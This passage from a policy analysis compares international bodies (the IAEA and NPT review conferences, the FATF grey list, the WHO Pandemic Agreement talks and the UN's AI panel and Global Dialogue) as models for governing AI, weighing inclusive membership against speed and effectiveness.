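The enlargement also depends on a list assigning every member to a region, and 90 per cent of those voting in both the board and the conference must approve it. During the negotiations Arab governments objected to placing Israel in the Middle Eastern group before a peace settlement, and members have yet to agree on a list. Regional groups can refuse applicants, and a state without a group cannot stand for election. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated the names of 17 states without a group. In 2021 it had told the conference that it had been trying to join one for 30 years.

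The design has nevertheless given the IAEA a board that includes the main nuclear powers and can act by vote, without everyone's consent. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Some proposals for limiting advanced AI use the agency as a model. Its history suggests that reserving seats for both capability and region can get an institution started, but that the original division of seats may be very hard to change.

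### Review conferences without agreement

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review how it is working, and they adopt a final document by consensus. They have not adopted one since 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

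The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without agreement, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted that the text say Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

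He had produced four versions of the text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed across those versions, including references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states that were expanding their arsenals, and a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which had expired in February. References to North Korea's weapons were also removed.

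Underdal's law explains why the draft became weaker, but weakening it did not produce an agreement. The United States wanted a sentence on Iran that Iran would not accept, so no wording could meet both governments' minimum terms. A year earlier, the IAEA's board had reached a decision on the same dispute because it could vote.

Observers disagree about how much this one quarrel is to blame. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the last three conferences and that future ones should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The cuts to the draft support the second view, since many concerned those five states' obligations rather than Iran.

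The failures leave members without an agreed way to press the nuclear-weapon states to do more, though they do not affect the treaty's legal force. The next conference is not due until 2031.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

States frustrated with the lack of disarmament negotiated a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, at a UN conference whose rules allowed a vote. None of the nuclear-armed states took part. The conference adopted the text in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

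The prohibition treaty applies the same rules to every member. Members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. Members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land under their control.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 75 parties and another 26 signatories by November 2026, according to ABC Color's *Guterres alerta de aumento de riesgo nuclear* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither has any member of NATO, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. The treaty's first review conference, chaired by South Africa, opened on 30 November, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026).

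The prohibition treaty has strict terms, but they require little change from its members, which had no nuclear weapons and had nearly all renounced them already under the NPT. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, as a similar ban did for landmines, and so influence governments that have not signed. The nuclear-armed states show little sign of this yet, and some are enlarging their arsenals.

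### Whether the treaty slowed the spread of weapons

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that ten might have them by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless efforts to stop their spread succeeded. More than 60 years later, nine states have them. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that these states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian.

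The gap between the forecast and the outcome is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Forecasters in the 1960s knew which countries would soon be able to build a bomb, but they knew less about which would want one. Even without the treaty, some governments might have decided against building one because of the cost or the danger of provoking their neighbours.

The treaty's record among its own members looks better. Of the more than 180 states that joined without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has acquired them. But states that didn't want the bomb were the most likely to join, so this record would look good even if the treaty had no effect. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this by estimating how inclined each state was to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result suggests that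 the treaty had an effect, although no statistical method can fully determine what governments secretly wanted.

A rival explanation is that states went without nuclear weapons mainly because of alliances and pressure from the superpowers. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but had American protection, and the Soviet Union kept its allies in eastern Europe from acquiring their own. Treaty membership alone was not enough to restrain South Korea or Taiwan. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while still trying to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. It dropped the purchase in early 1976 after the United States warned that the deal would endanger their alliance. Taiwan had ratified in 1970, but it took American pressure to end its weapons work in 1988.

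Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared, but they discovered its large secret nuclear weapons programme only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa gave up its weapons before it joined, when the Cold War was ending and the government was preparing to abandon apartheid, so the treaty did more to confirm that decision than to cause it.

The treaty also made superpower pressure more effective. An ally could more easily join a treaty that bound its neighbours too than accept a demand made of it alone, and international inspectors could then check whether it complied. Without the treaty, the United States would have had to negotiate and verify each promise separately, and it would have had less influence over neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, which had both considered building a bomb.

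Near-universal membership of the treaty probably slowed proliferation, mainly by assuring governments that their neighbours were also doing without nuclear weapons. That assurance was missing in South Asia. Pakistan's leaders decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after a military defeat by India, and stepped up the effort when India tested one in 1974. Pakistan later offered to join the treaty if India would, but India refused.

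## Money-laundering rules written by a few states and applied to all

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering, the practice of disguising criminal profits as legitimate income. About 40 members write the standards, and more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow them. This arrangement is the main alternative to open membership. The task force has no founding treaty, and its standards are not legally binding.

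The G7 countries and the European Commission created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 with eight other countries, seven of them European. The United States had made money laundering a crime three years earlier. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained that it wanted other countries to do the same because American banks would otherwise be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, and criminals could launder their money abroad.

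The Financial Action Task Force published its first 40 recommendations in April 1990, nine months after G7 leaders agreed to set it up. The formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took about as long, but governments then had to ratify that treaty. The task force has since admitted China, India and Indonesia, among others. It chooses new members partly by the size of their economies and financial sectors, so most small states have no prospect of joining.

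### From a recommendation to a bank's decision

The recommendations set out which laws governments should pass and what governments should require banks to do. For example, a bank must verify who its customers are, understand their business and check riskier customers more closely. The task force added rules on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Morse, those attacks cost between $300,000 and $500,000, and most of the money reached the hijackers through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged.

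Experts from other governments and international bodies then evaluate each country. They rate its laws against the 40 recommendations, visit to see how well the system works in practice, and discuss a draft report with its government. Nine regional bodies evaluate most non-members. The Caribbean body, for instance, applies the task force's recommendations to Jamaica, which had no vote on them. The current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last almost six years. Countries now receive a list of priority reforms to complete within three years, according to FATF (2025).

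The task force may put a country with enough failing ratings on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan to fix their weaknesses. Those on the blacklist have more serious failings, and the task force asks all governments to apply extra checks to them or, in the worst cases, countermeasures such as restrictions on financial dealings. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on the blacklist in November 2026. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes a typical grey listing. The task force listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024, found in June 2026 that it had largely completed its plan, sent experts to check, and removed it that October.

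Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks have their own reasons to respond. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen their customers, and Morse put these fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore score customers for risk, partly by country, and the lists are a ready-made measure of country risk. Payments to a listed country may take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks stop serving it altogether. Banks in the listed country then press their own government for stricter regulation, which they would normally oppose. Morse found that in the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also lobbied for reform.

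Like the ozone treaty's trade limits, listing makes it costly to stay outside the rules, but here private companies impose most of the cost. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a review of Morse's book on the subject, notes that this makes listing politically easier for the United States. Governments can find it harder to list countries themselves. In 2019 the European Commission proposed its own list of 23 high-risk jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The EU's member governments unanimously rejected it after Saudi Arabia and the United States protested.

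### The first blacklist and its replacement

For its first decade the task force relied on evaluation and peer pressure among its members. In 2000 and 2001 it reviewed 47 non-member countries and territories and named 23 as "non-cooperative". They included Russia, Israel, the Philippines and several small islands in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Most changed their laws, and the task force took the last country, Myanmar, off the list in 2006.

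Many governments considered the exercise illegitimate because the task force threatened outsiders with penalties while reviewing its own members separately. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), to which most of the targeted countries belonged, wanted a more cooperative approach. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank agreed to a trial programme in which they would help assess countries against the recommendations, on condition that the task force did not start another round of blacklisting during the trial. The task force never resumed the exercise in that form.

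The present listing system began in February 2010, relies on published evaluations, and applies to both members and outsiders. Greece and Turkey, both members, were among the first countries listed. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) credits the listing process with near-universal adoption of the standards but notes that the process remains controversial among small and developing countries.

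### What listing does to a country's finances

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF study, estimates how much foreign money a country loses when the task force grey-lists it. The sample covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. The main analysis uses the 81 with enough data, 28 of which had been grey-listed. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because a country may be listed during a recession or political crisis that would have driven investors away anyway.

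Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables with little predictive value. They ran it once to find predictors of capital inflows and again to find predictors of listing, then included both sets in an ordinary regression.

They found that inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, this would be a loss of $1.9 billion a quarter. The estimate falls to 4.8 per cent if the analysis covers one quarter on either side of the announcement instead of three. Listings also made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations, so a few countries could have strongly influenced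 the result.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a smaller effect. It estimates that listing reduces inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. It also compares flows just before and just after the task force published its decisions and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which makes it less likely that a gradual economic decline explains the result. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, possibly because foreign banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

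Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved resources away from listed states. Her estimate of a roughly 15 per cent drop in bank lending used only ten listed countries, because data on the others were incomplete. Other researchers later questioned whether there is any general effect. When they repeated the analysis without the control variables, so that they could include all 47 listed countries, the estimated drop shrank to less than 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant fall in portfolio inflows, direct investment or World Bank aid. They suggest that banks pay less attention to the lists than people assume, since banks can buy detailed information about individual customers.

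Listing probably reduces some inflows, as payment records also suggest. A study of transfers between 2004 and 2014, which Kida and Paetzold cite, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. But the size of the loss is uncertain, and governments may be responding to a penalty they overestimate.

### More laws, but not necessarily less crime

The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. Morse reports that fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. This increase followed the start of the new lists. If the September 11 attacks had been enough to persuade governments, most of these laws should have come sooner. Morse's statistical analysis also found that listing significantly increased the number of states with such laws. But listed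 states had more left to reform, so some would have passed laws in those years anyway.

In 2022 the task force reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that most were much less effective in practice. The gap is widest in the poorest countries. Evaluators rated effectiveness as low on 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the states that the United Nations classes as least developed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

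In research published as a book in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the recommendation that firms that set up companies for clients should identify those clients. Posing as consultants, they emailed such firms in over 180 countries more than 7,000 times. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which the task force had pressured for years, asked for it more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

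Nobody has a reliable measure of how much money criminals launder, so researchers cannot tell whether the total has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results concern financial pressure, not reductions in crime. States have adopted the task force's standards very widely, but the number of laws passed is a poor guide to how strict those laws are.

### Who pays, and who escapes

Poor countries bear much of the economic cost of rules they did not write. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses from listing were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those most open to trade and foreign capital. They also cite research linking grey-listing to reduced development aid. A government under this pressure may pass laws it lacks the means to enforce. In a 2025 study cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing can trap developing countries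 in cycles of superficial compliance.

Banks may also withdraw from a whole country instead of checking each customer. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from a small country and estimates a 1 per cent chance each year that business there will lead to a $1 billion fine. The expected fine is $10 million a year, so the bank is better off leaving, even if almost all its customers there are honest. Families who depend on money from relatives abroad may then lose a cheap way to receive it. Some may turn to informal channels that regulators cannot see, which would defeat the purpose of the rules.

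Critics also argue that the task force treats its members more gently than non-members. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan are among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy but have never been listed. It also suggests that Canada deserved closer scrutiny after a series of studies found rampant money laundering in British Columbia. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but has not put Russia on either list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

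Members can be grey-listed too. South Africa, the only African member, spent more than two years on the list before it left in October 2025. But after the list was updated in October 2026, none of the 18 countries and territories on it was a member of the task force in its own right. This does not prove bias, because members tend to be richer and can afford better regulators. The new evaluation of the United States will be a useful test for bias. The task force adopted it in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

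### The task force's replies

The task force has changed its listing criteria in response to these complaints. The new rules, which it announced in October 2024 and applies in the current round, prioritise for review any country with failing ratings that is a member, has a high income or has a financial sector worth more than $10 billion (FATF, 2024). The task force will generally not review the least developed countries unless it finds a significant risk, and it may give those it does review two years to improve before deciding whether to list them. It expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute, said in *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (RUSI, 2024) that the task force should also hold international financial centres to higher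 standards.

The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that members also agreed in October 2026 to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries. The task force responds to concerns about banks withdrawing from grey-listed countries by saying that it does not ask for extra checks on every customer from those countries. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) confirms that grey-listing alone does not require American banks to make such checks. Banks that fear a large fine may still decide that leaving is safer.

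Non-members have also gained more access to meetings. Since 2024 the task force has invited a few of them to attend for a year at a time as individual countries, instead of only through their regional bodies. Jamaica and Nigeria were among the earlier guests, and Barbados, Namibia and Thailand followed in 2026, according to AML Intelligence. At three guests a year, inviting each of the roughly 160 non-members once would take more than 50 years. In June 2026 the task force also launched a Global Strategy Group, where the heads of the regional bodies advise its president (FATF, 2026). The group can only advise, so the members still decide on the standards and the lists.

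### When the method would fail

The method works only if non-members need something that members control. Most countries need access to banks in New York, London and other large financial centres to pay for imports and borrow abroad, and member states regulate those banks. Proposals to certify states' AI rules would need similar leverage, perhaps through control of advanced chips.

The threat has little force against a country already cut off from international banking. Iran and North Korea, the only countries subject to countermeasures, had less to lose by refusing to comply because sanctions had already excluded them from most of it. The threat may also be weak against a country that investors find too attractive to leave. Vietnam has been on the grey list since 2023, and foreign manufacturers have continued to invest there. In October 2026 the task force was still complaining about Vietnam's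 slow progress and gave it until February 2027 to improve.

The method could also become less effective more widely. Countries might build payment systems that avoid Western banks, or regulators in the main financial centres might stop punishing banks for poor checks. Governments might also conclude that listing harms them less than they feared. Many non-members would then have less reason to keep following the standards, because they had little say in them.

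## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and the time it took to negotiate with every state

Every WHO member could help write the Pandemic Agreement, whereas most of the countries that follow the money-laundering standards had no say in them. The agreement is a treaty on preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines, drugs and tests during them. The WHO's assembly adopted it in May 2025, about three and a half years after deciding to negotiate it. No state has ratified it, because it does not open for signature until governments finish an annex they still disagree on.

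### Five years of talks

At a special session in December 2021, the assembly set up a negotiating body open to all members and asked for a text by May 2024. The negotiators missed that deadline. The assembly gave them up to another year, and they met six more times, according to the report WHO (2025) sent to the assembly with the agreed text.

The final meeting, in April 2025, included more than 24 hours of continuous talks. Negotiators broke off at about nine on a Saturday morning with one article unsettled and agreed on the whole text early the following Wednesday.

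Slovakia then unexpectedly called for a vote. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, claimed the agreement violated the sovereignty of states. On 19 May a committee of the assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the abstaining states as Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. Some of the other 59 members were absent, and some had lost their vote because they owed dues. The full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

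The WHO's constitution lets the assembly adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so Slovakia could not have blocked the agreement alone. Negotiators still sought consensus throughout, because a government that loses a vote can decline to ratify.

The assembly gave a new working group until May 2026 to write the annex. The group missed that deadline too, and the new target is May 2027, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. The co-chairs reported significant progress, and three more rounds will follow between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Some delegations at the September round saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully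 with PABS negotiations* (2026).

The agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 and took effect 21 months after its adoption. If the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes about as long, the Pandemic Agreement will take effect in early 2029, more than seven years after the decision to negotiate it.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

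Scientists need a sample of a new pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, to design tests, drugs and vaccines. An outbreak can start in almost any country, but only a few have large vaccine industries. Those few generally want samples and sequences quickly and with few conditions. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* that many poorer countries want an enforceable share of the resulting products in return.

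Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu in early 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. The government feared that Indonesians would be unable to afford the vaccine. WHO members took until 2011 to agree on a system in which companies that receive samples of pandemic influenza promise vaccines or other help in return. The system covers only influenza, so it did not apply to Covid-19.

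The Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange to other pathogens. Under Article 12, each "participating manufacturer" would sign a contract with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it made them, for distribution according to risk and need. It would have to donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would set aside about 10 million, at least 5 million of them free.

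The agreement does not define an affordable price, and it leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to the annex. If some companies stayed out, the WHO would receive less than 20 per cent of all doses under the agreement. For example, if the companies that signed contracts made 60 per cent of the world's vaccines, the WHO would receive about 12 per cent.

Each side can hold up the other because Article 12 puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing" and requires all parts of the system to start together. Drug-producing countries cannot secure samples, and poorer countries cannot secure vaccines, until the terms for both are settled. Under Article 31 of the text published by WHO (2025), signature must wait for the annex, so the dispute also delays the rest of the treaty, including its provisions on disease surveillance and supply chains. This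 rule protects developing countries from a treaty that takes effect without the vaccine terms, but it also helps any government that dislikes those terms to delay the treaty.

Companies may need only a pathogen's genetic sequence, not a sample, to design a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine designers began working from it within days. Developed countries now want users to be able to obtain sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that the WHO could not hold anonymous users to any promise to share vaccines.

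African governments have proposed that samples and data stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would then need an access agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before it could use the samples or data (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's eastern Mediterranean region, argued in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Its delegate said countries will share confidently "when they can see what comes back".

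Tracing every sequence may be impractical, however. Greenup and colleagues point out that thousands of databases hold billions of sequences, and that sequences from different organisms can be very similar. They suggest leaving access open and checking whether a company has used the data when it publishes research, applies for a patent or seeks approval for a product. The duty to share benefits would begin once the company had something to sell. Research could proceed without delay, but a country would have to give up its data before it knew whether anyone would honour that duty.

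### What the negotiators softened

The table compares the first full draft, which WHO circulated in February 2023, with the final text.

| Subject | First draft, 2023 | Final text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents during a pandemic | Parties will support temporary waivers | Parties cooperate, as appropriate, on temporary measures they have agreed to in other bodies |
| Royalties owed by manufacturers in developing countries | Parties encourage patent holders to waive or manage them, and require this, as appropriate, of those that received public money | Parties encourage patent holders to forgo them or charge reasonable ones |
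| Transfer of manufacturing know-how | On mutually agreed terms | "As mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken" |
| Products for the WHO | 20 per cent, half donated and half at affordable prices | A target of 20 per cent, at least half of it donated |
| Sharing of samples | Within a number of hours to be decided | Left to the annex |

The final deadlock, in April 2025, was over technology transfer. Some countries wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted governments to be able to compel companies to share their know-how in a crisis. According to Greenup and colleagues, the talks nearly collapsed when the European Union, spurred on by Germany, pressed for a definition. The footnote that settled the dispute also preserves states' rights under other treaties, so a government can still use trade law to license a local company to make a patented drug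 without the owner's consent. Such a licence does not supply the know-how, which for a vaccine is often harder to obtain than the patent.

The first draft had already made transfers depend on mutually agreed terms, so the footnote was a smaller concession than the dispute over it suggests. Developing countries lost more when negotiators dropped the promise to support patent waivers. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Treaty Zero Draft Proposes WHO Gets 20% of Products* (2023) had predicted that the drug industry's influence, particularly in the EU, would prevent the draft from surviving in its original form.

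Negotiators kept the figure of 20 per cent through more than two years of bargaining but narrowed its scope. The first draft treated anyone who made a pandemic vaccine as having used the pathogen, whatever technology they used, which would have made it harder for a company to claim that it owed nothing. A later draft, described in Health Policy Watch's *New Pandemic Agreement Draft Lands*, applied the same percentages to international health emergencies that fall short of a pandemic. The final agreement requires only that the annex include "options" for access in those emergencies.

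Poorer countries also got some provisions softened. Developed countries had wanted strong duties to prevent outbreaks, for example by monitoring diseases in livestock and wildlife. Many developing countries said they could not afford these measures without help, and from mid-2023 the drafts gave governments more discretion. The final text makes several duties subject to available resources. Greenup and colleagues report that delegations often seemed to trade concessions on prevention for concessions on sharing vaccines.

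Underdal's law describes these changes well, except that the least willing states varied by subject. The producers limited the duties on technology, and the poorer countries limited those on prevention. Third World Network complains that, apart from the pending annex, the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments. Its planned compliance body can only make recommendations, not punish states. Article 22 denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans.

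### Withdrawals from the WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to the American government, the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave as well.

American delegates stopped attending the talks before the agreement was complete, starting with the February 2025 round. Some observers thought their absence, together with funding cuts and a sense of urgency, made the other delegations more constructive. A negotiation may well become easier when a reluctant state leaves, but the United States was also the WHO's largest funder and a leading vaccine producer.

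The United States had provided roughly a sixth of the WHO's income. In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent, but the $4.2 billion budget they approved for 2026 and 2027 was still about a fifth below the original proposal. The WHO has had to cut staff while preparing to run the new agreement.

American companies such as Pfizer and Moderna could still sign contracts with the WHO, which would bind the companies but not their governments. But the United States would have no duty under the agreement to let the doses leave the country. In early 2021 it gave its own orders priority over exports. It also hosts GenBank, one of the main public databases of genetic sequences, and Greenup and colleagues warn that databases in countries outside the agreement may not comply with its rules.

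The Pandemic Agreement is open to "all States", so a country that leaves the WHO can still join, though the United States has shown no interest in doing so. The wording does little to help Taiwan join.

### The faster amendment of the health regulations

The International Health Regulations require governments to tell the WHO about outbreaks that might spread across borders. Nearly the same states amended these rules while they were negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, and finished in about half the time. The working group on the amendments first met in November 2022, and the assembly adopted them on 1 June 2024, less than 19 months later. Negotiators on the Pandemic Agreement took almost 38 months from their first meeting to agree on a text, which still lacked its annex.

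The number of states therefore cannot explain the whole delay. The amendments revised rules that already bound 196 parties. They introduced a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of all the parties to promote compliance. They also created a body, with no fund of its own, to help countries find money. None of these changes required a drug company to give up products or know-how.

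The amendments could take effect sooner than the Pandemic Agreement, which binds only states that ratify it. Like the ozone treaty's adjustments, the amendments need no ratification, though a party can reject them by a deadline. The United States rejected them, but they still took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025.

The comparison is imperfect because delegates could leave the hardest questions to the other negotiation, which made the regulations easier to finish. A large membership may also cause more delay on divisive subjects. Even so, nearly 200 states agreed on binding rules in less than two years when those rules placed only modest burdens on them.

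### Whether a smaller group should have gone first

Defenders of the slow, inclusive process cite the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2021 the WHO's director-general and other leaders told the G20 that high-income countries had administered 133 vaccine doses per 100 people, and low-income countries four. Rich countries had bought the first supplies, in some cases far more than they needed. In May 2020 the WHO had created a pool for companies to share Covid-19 technology voluntarily, but vaccine makers ignored it.

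COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for distribution worldwide, showed that a smaller effort could start quickly but fall short. The WHO and two international vaccine organisations launched it within months of the first outbreak. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half that. Rich countries got doses first, and India, the home of its largest supplier, restricted exports when its own epidemic worsened. COVAX had no treaty that obliged governments to allow its doses to be exported.

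Poorer countries would have had little reason to trust a treaty written by vaccine-producing countries. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa. A country that expects travel bans and no vaccines may delay reporting the next outbreak, which would endanger everyone.

The main argument for negotiating with a smaller group is the time lost. If a new pandemic had begun in late 2026, the WHO would have had no more legal claim to vaccines than in 2020, except for influenza. Producing countries could have encouraged their companies to sign contracts with the WHO years ago, and each contract would have been useful however many states took part. In 2022 the World Bank, with the G20's support, set up a Pandemic Fund in only a few months to pay for laboratories and disease surveillance in poorer countries.

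Including every state does not guarantee poorer countries a better result either. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that the World Trade Organization temporarily waive patent rules. Its members took 20 months to agree on a much narrower decision, which left out Covid-19 treatments and did not address know-how.

A few producers could supply a large stock of vaccines by themselves, so a small group could have started with vaccines and added other countries later. But pathogen samples must come from whichever country has the outbreak, and the producers would have had to promise doses before anyone promised them samples. They have preferred to trade doses for samples.

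Under the agreement's rules, fewer than a third of the WHO's members could bring it into force, if they could sign it. Unlike the ozone treaty, it does not require the main producers to be among them. If the talks fail again in 2027, the assembly could try to adopt the annex by a two-thirds vote and let the willing states go ahead. If the producers lost that vote and stayed out, there might be few vaccines to distribute under the treaty. If African and Asian countries stayed out instead, the producers would have no assurance of getting samples from many of the places where the next outbreak might begin.

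## The United Nations process on AI, in which every state has a seat

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, examined seven prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue, at which every member state has a seat, but neither body can make rules.

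The advisory body's choice of sample affects both figures. It included only cross-regional efforts that began outside the UN. These were principles from the OECD and the G20, ministerial statements from the G7 and from a partnership launched by Canada and France, declarations from two AI summits, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Only G7 members could sign the G7's statement, so no other country could have been part of all seven efforts. The advisory body left out three UN texts, which it listed in a footnote: a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, and two General Assembly resolutions that passed without a vote in 2024. Nearly every state had therefore accepted some international text on AI, but the 118 were missing from the smaller groups that had written most of the others.

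### What resolution 79/325 created

UN members promised the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, as part of a non-binding agreement on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. Chesterman, who had been the advisory body's principal researcher, recalls that there was no support for anything more ambitious and no money for it. Governments took almost another year to settle the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325, passed without a vote on 26 August 2025.

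The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. They must disclose conflicts of interest and elect co-chairs from developed and developing countries, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count*. Their main task is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a yearly report. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* quotes the requirement that the report be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the experts could report that a safeguard often fails but could not tell governments to require a better one.

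The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its purpose, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to discuss cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned. Two co-chairs, both national ambassadors, summarise the discussion, and no state has to approve the summary. This avoids the kind of deadlock over a final text that ended the last three reviews of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it also means that the summary commits no state to anything.

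Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. A draft resolution that the United Nations published in July 2025 limited them to "the non-military domain". The restriction probably made the resolution easier to pass, since the main military powers disagree about AI weapons. But it excludes some of the most dangerous uses of AI, and the boundary is hard to draw because armed forces can use the same models as civilians.

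The first Dialogue met 22 months after governments promised it. Nearly the same states took much longer to agree on the Pandemic Agreement. As with the health regulations, a large membership was not a major obstacle when governments had little to give up.

### Appointing the panel

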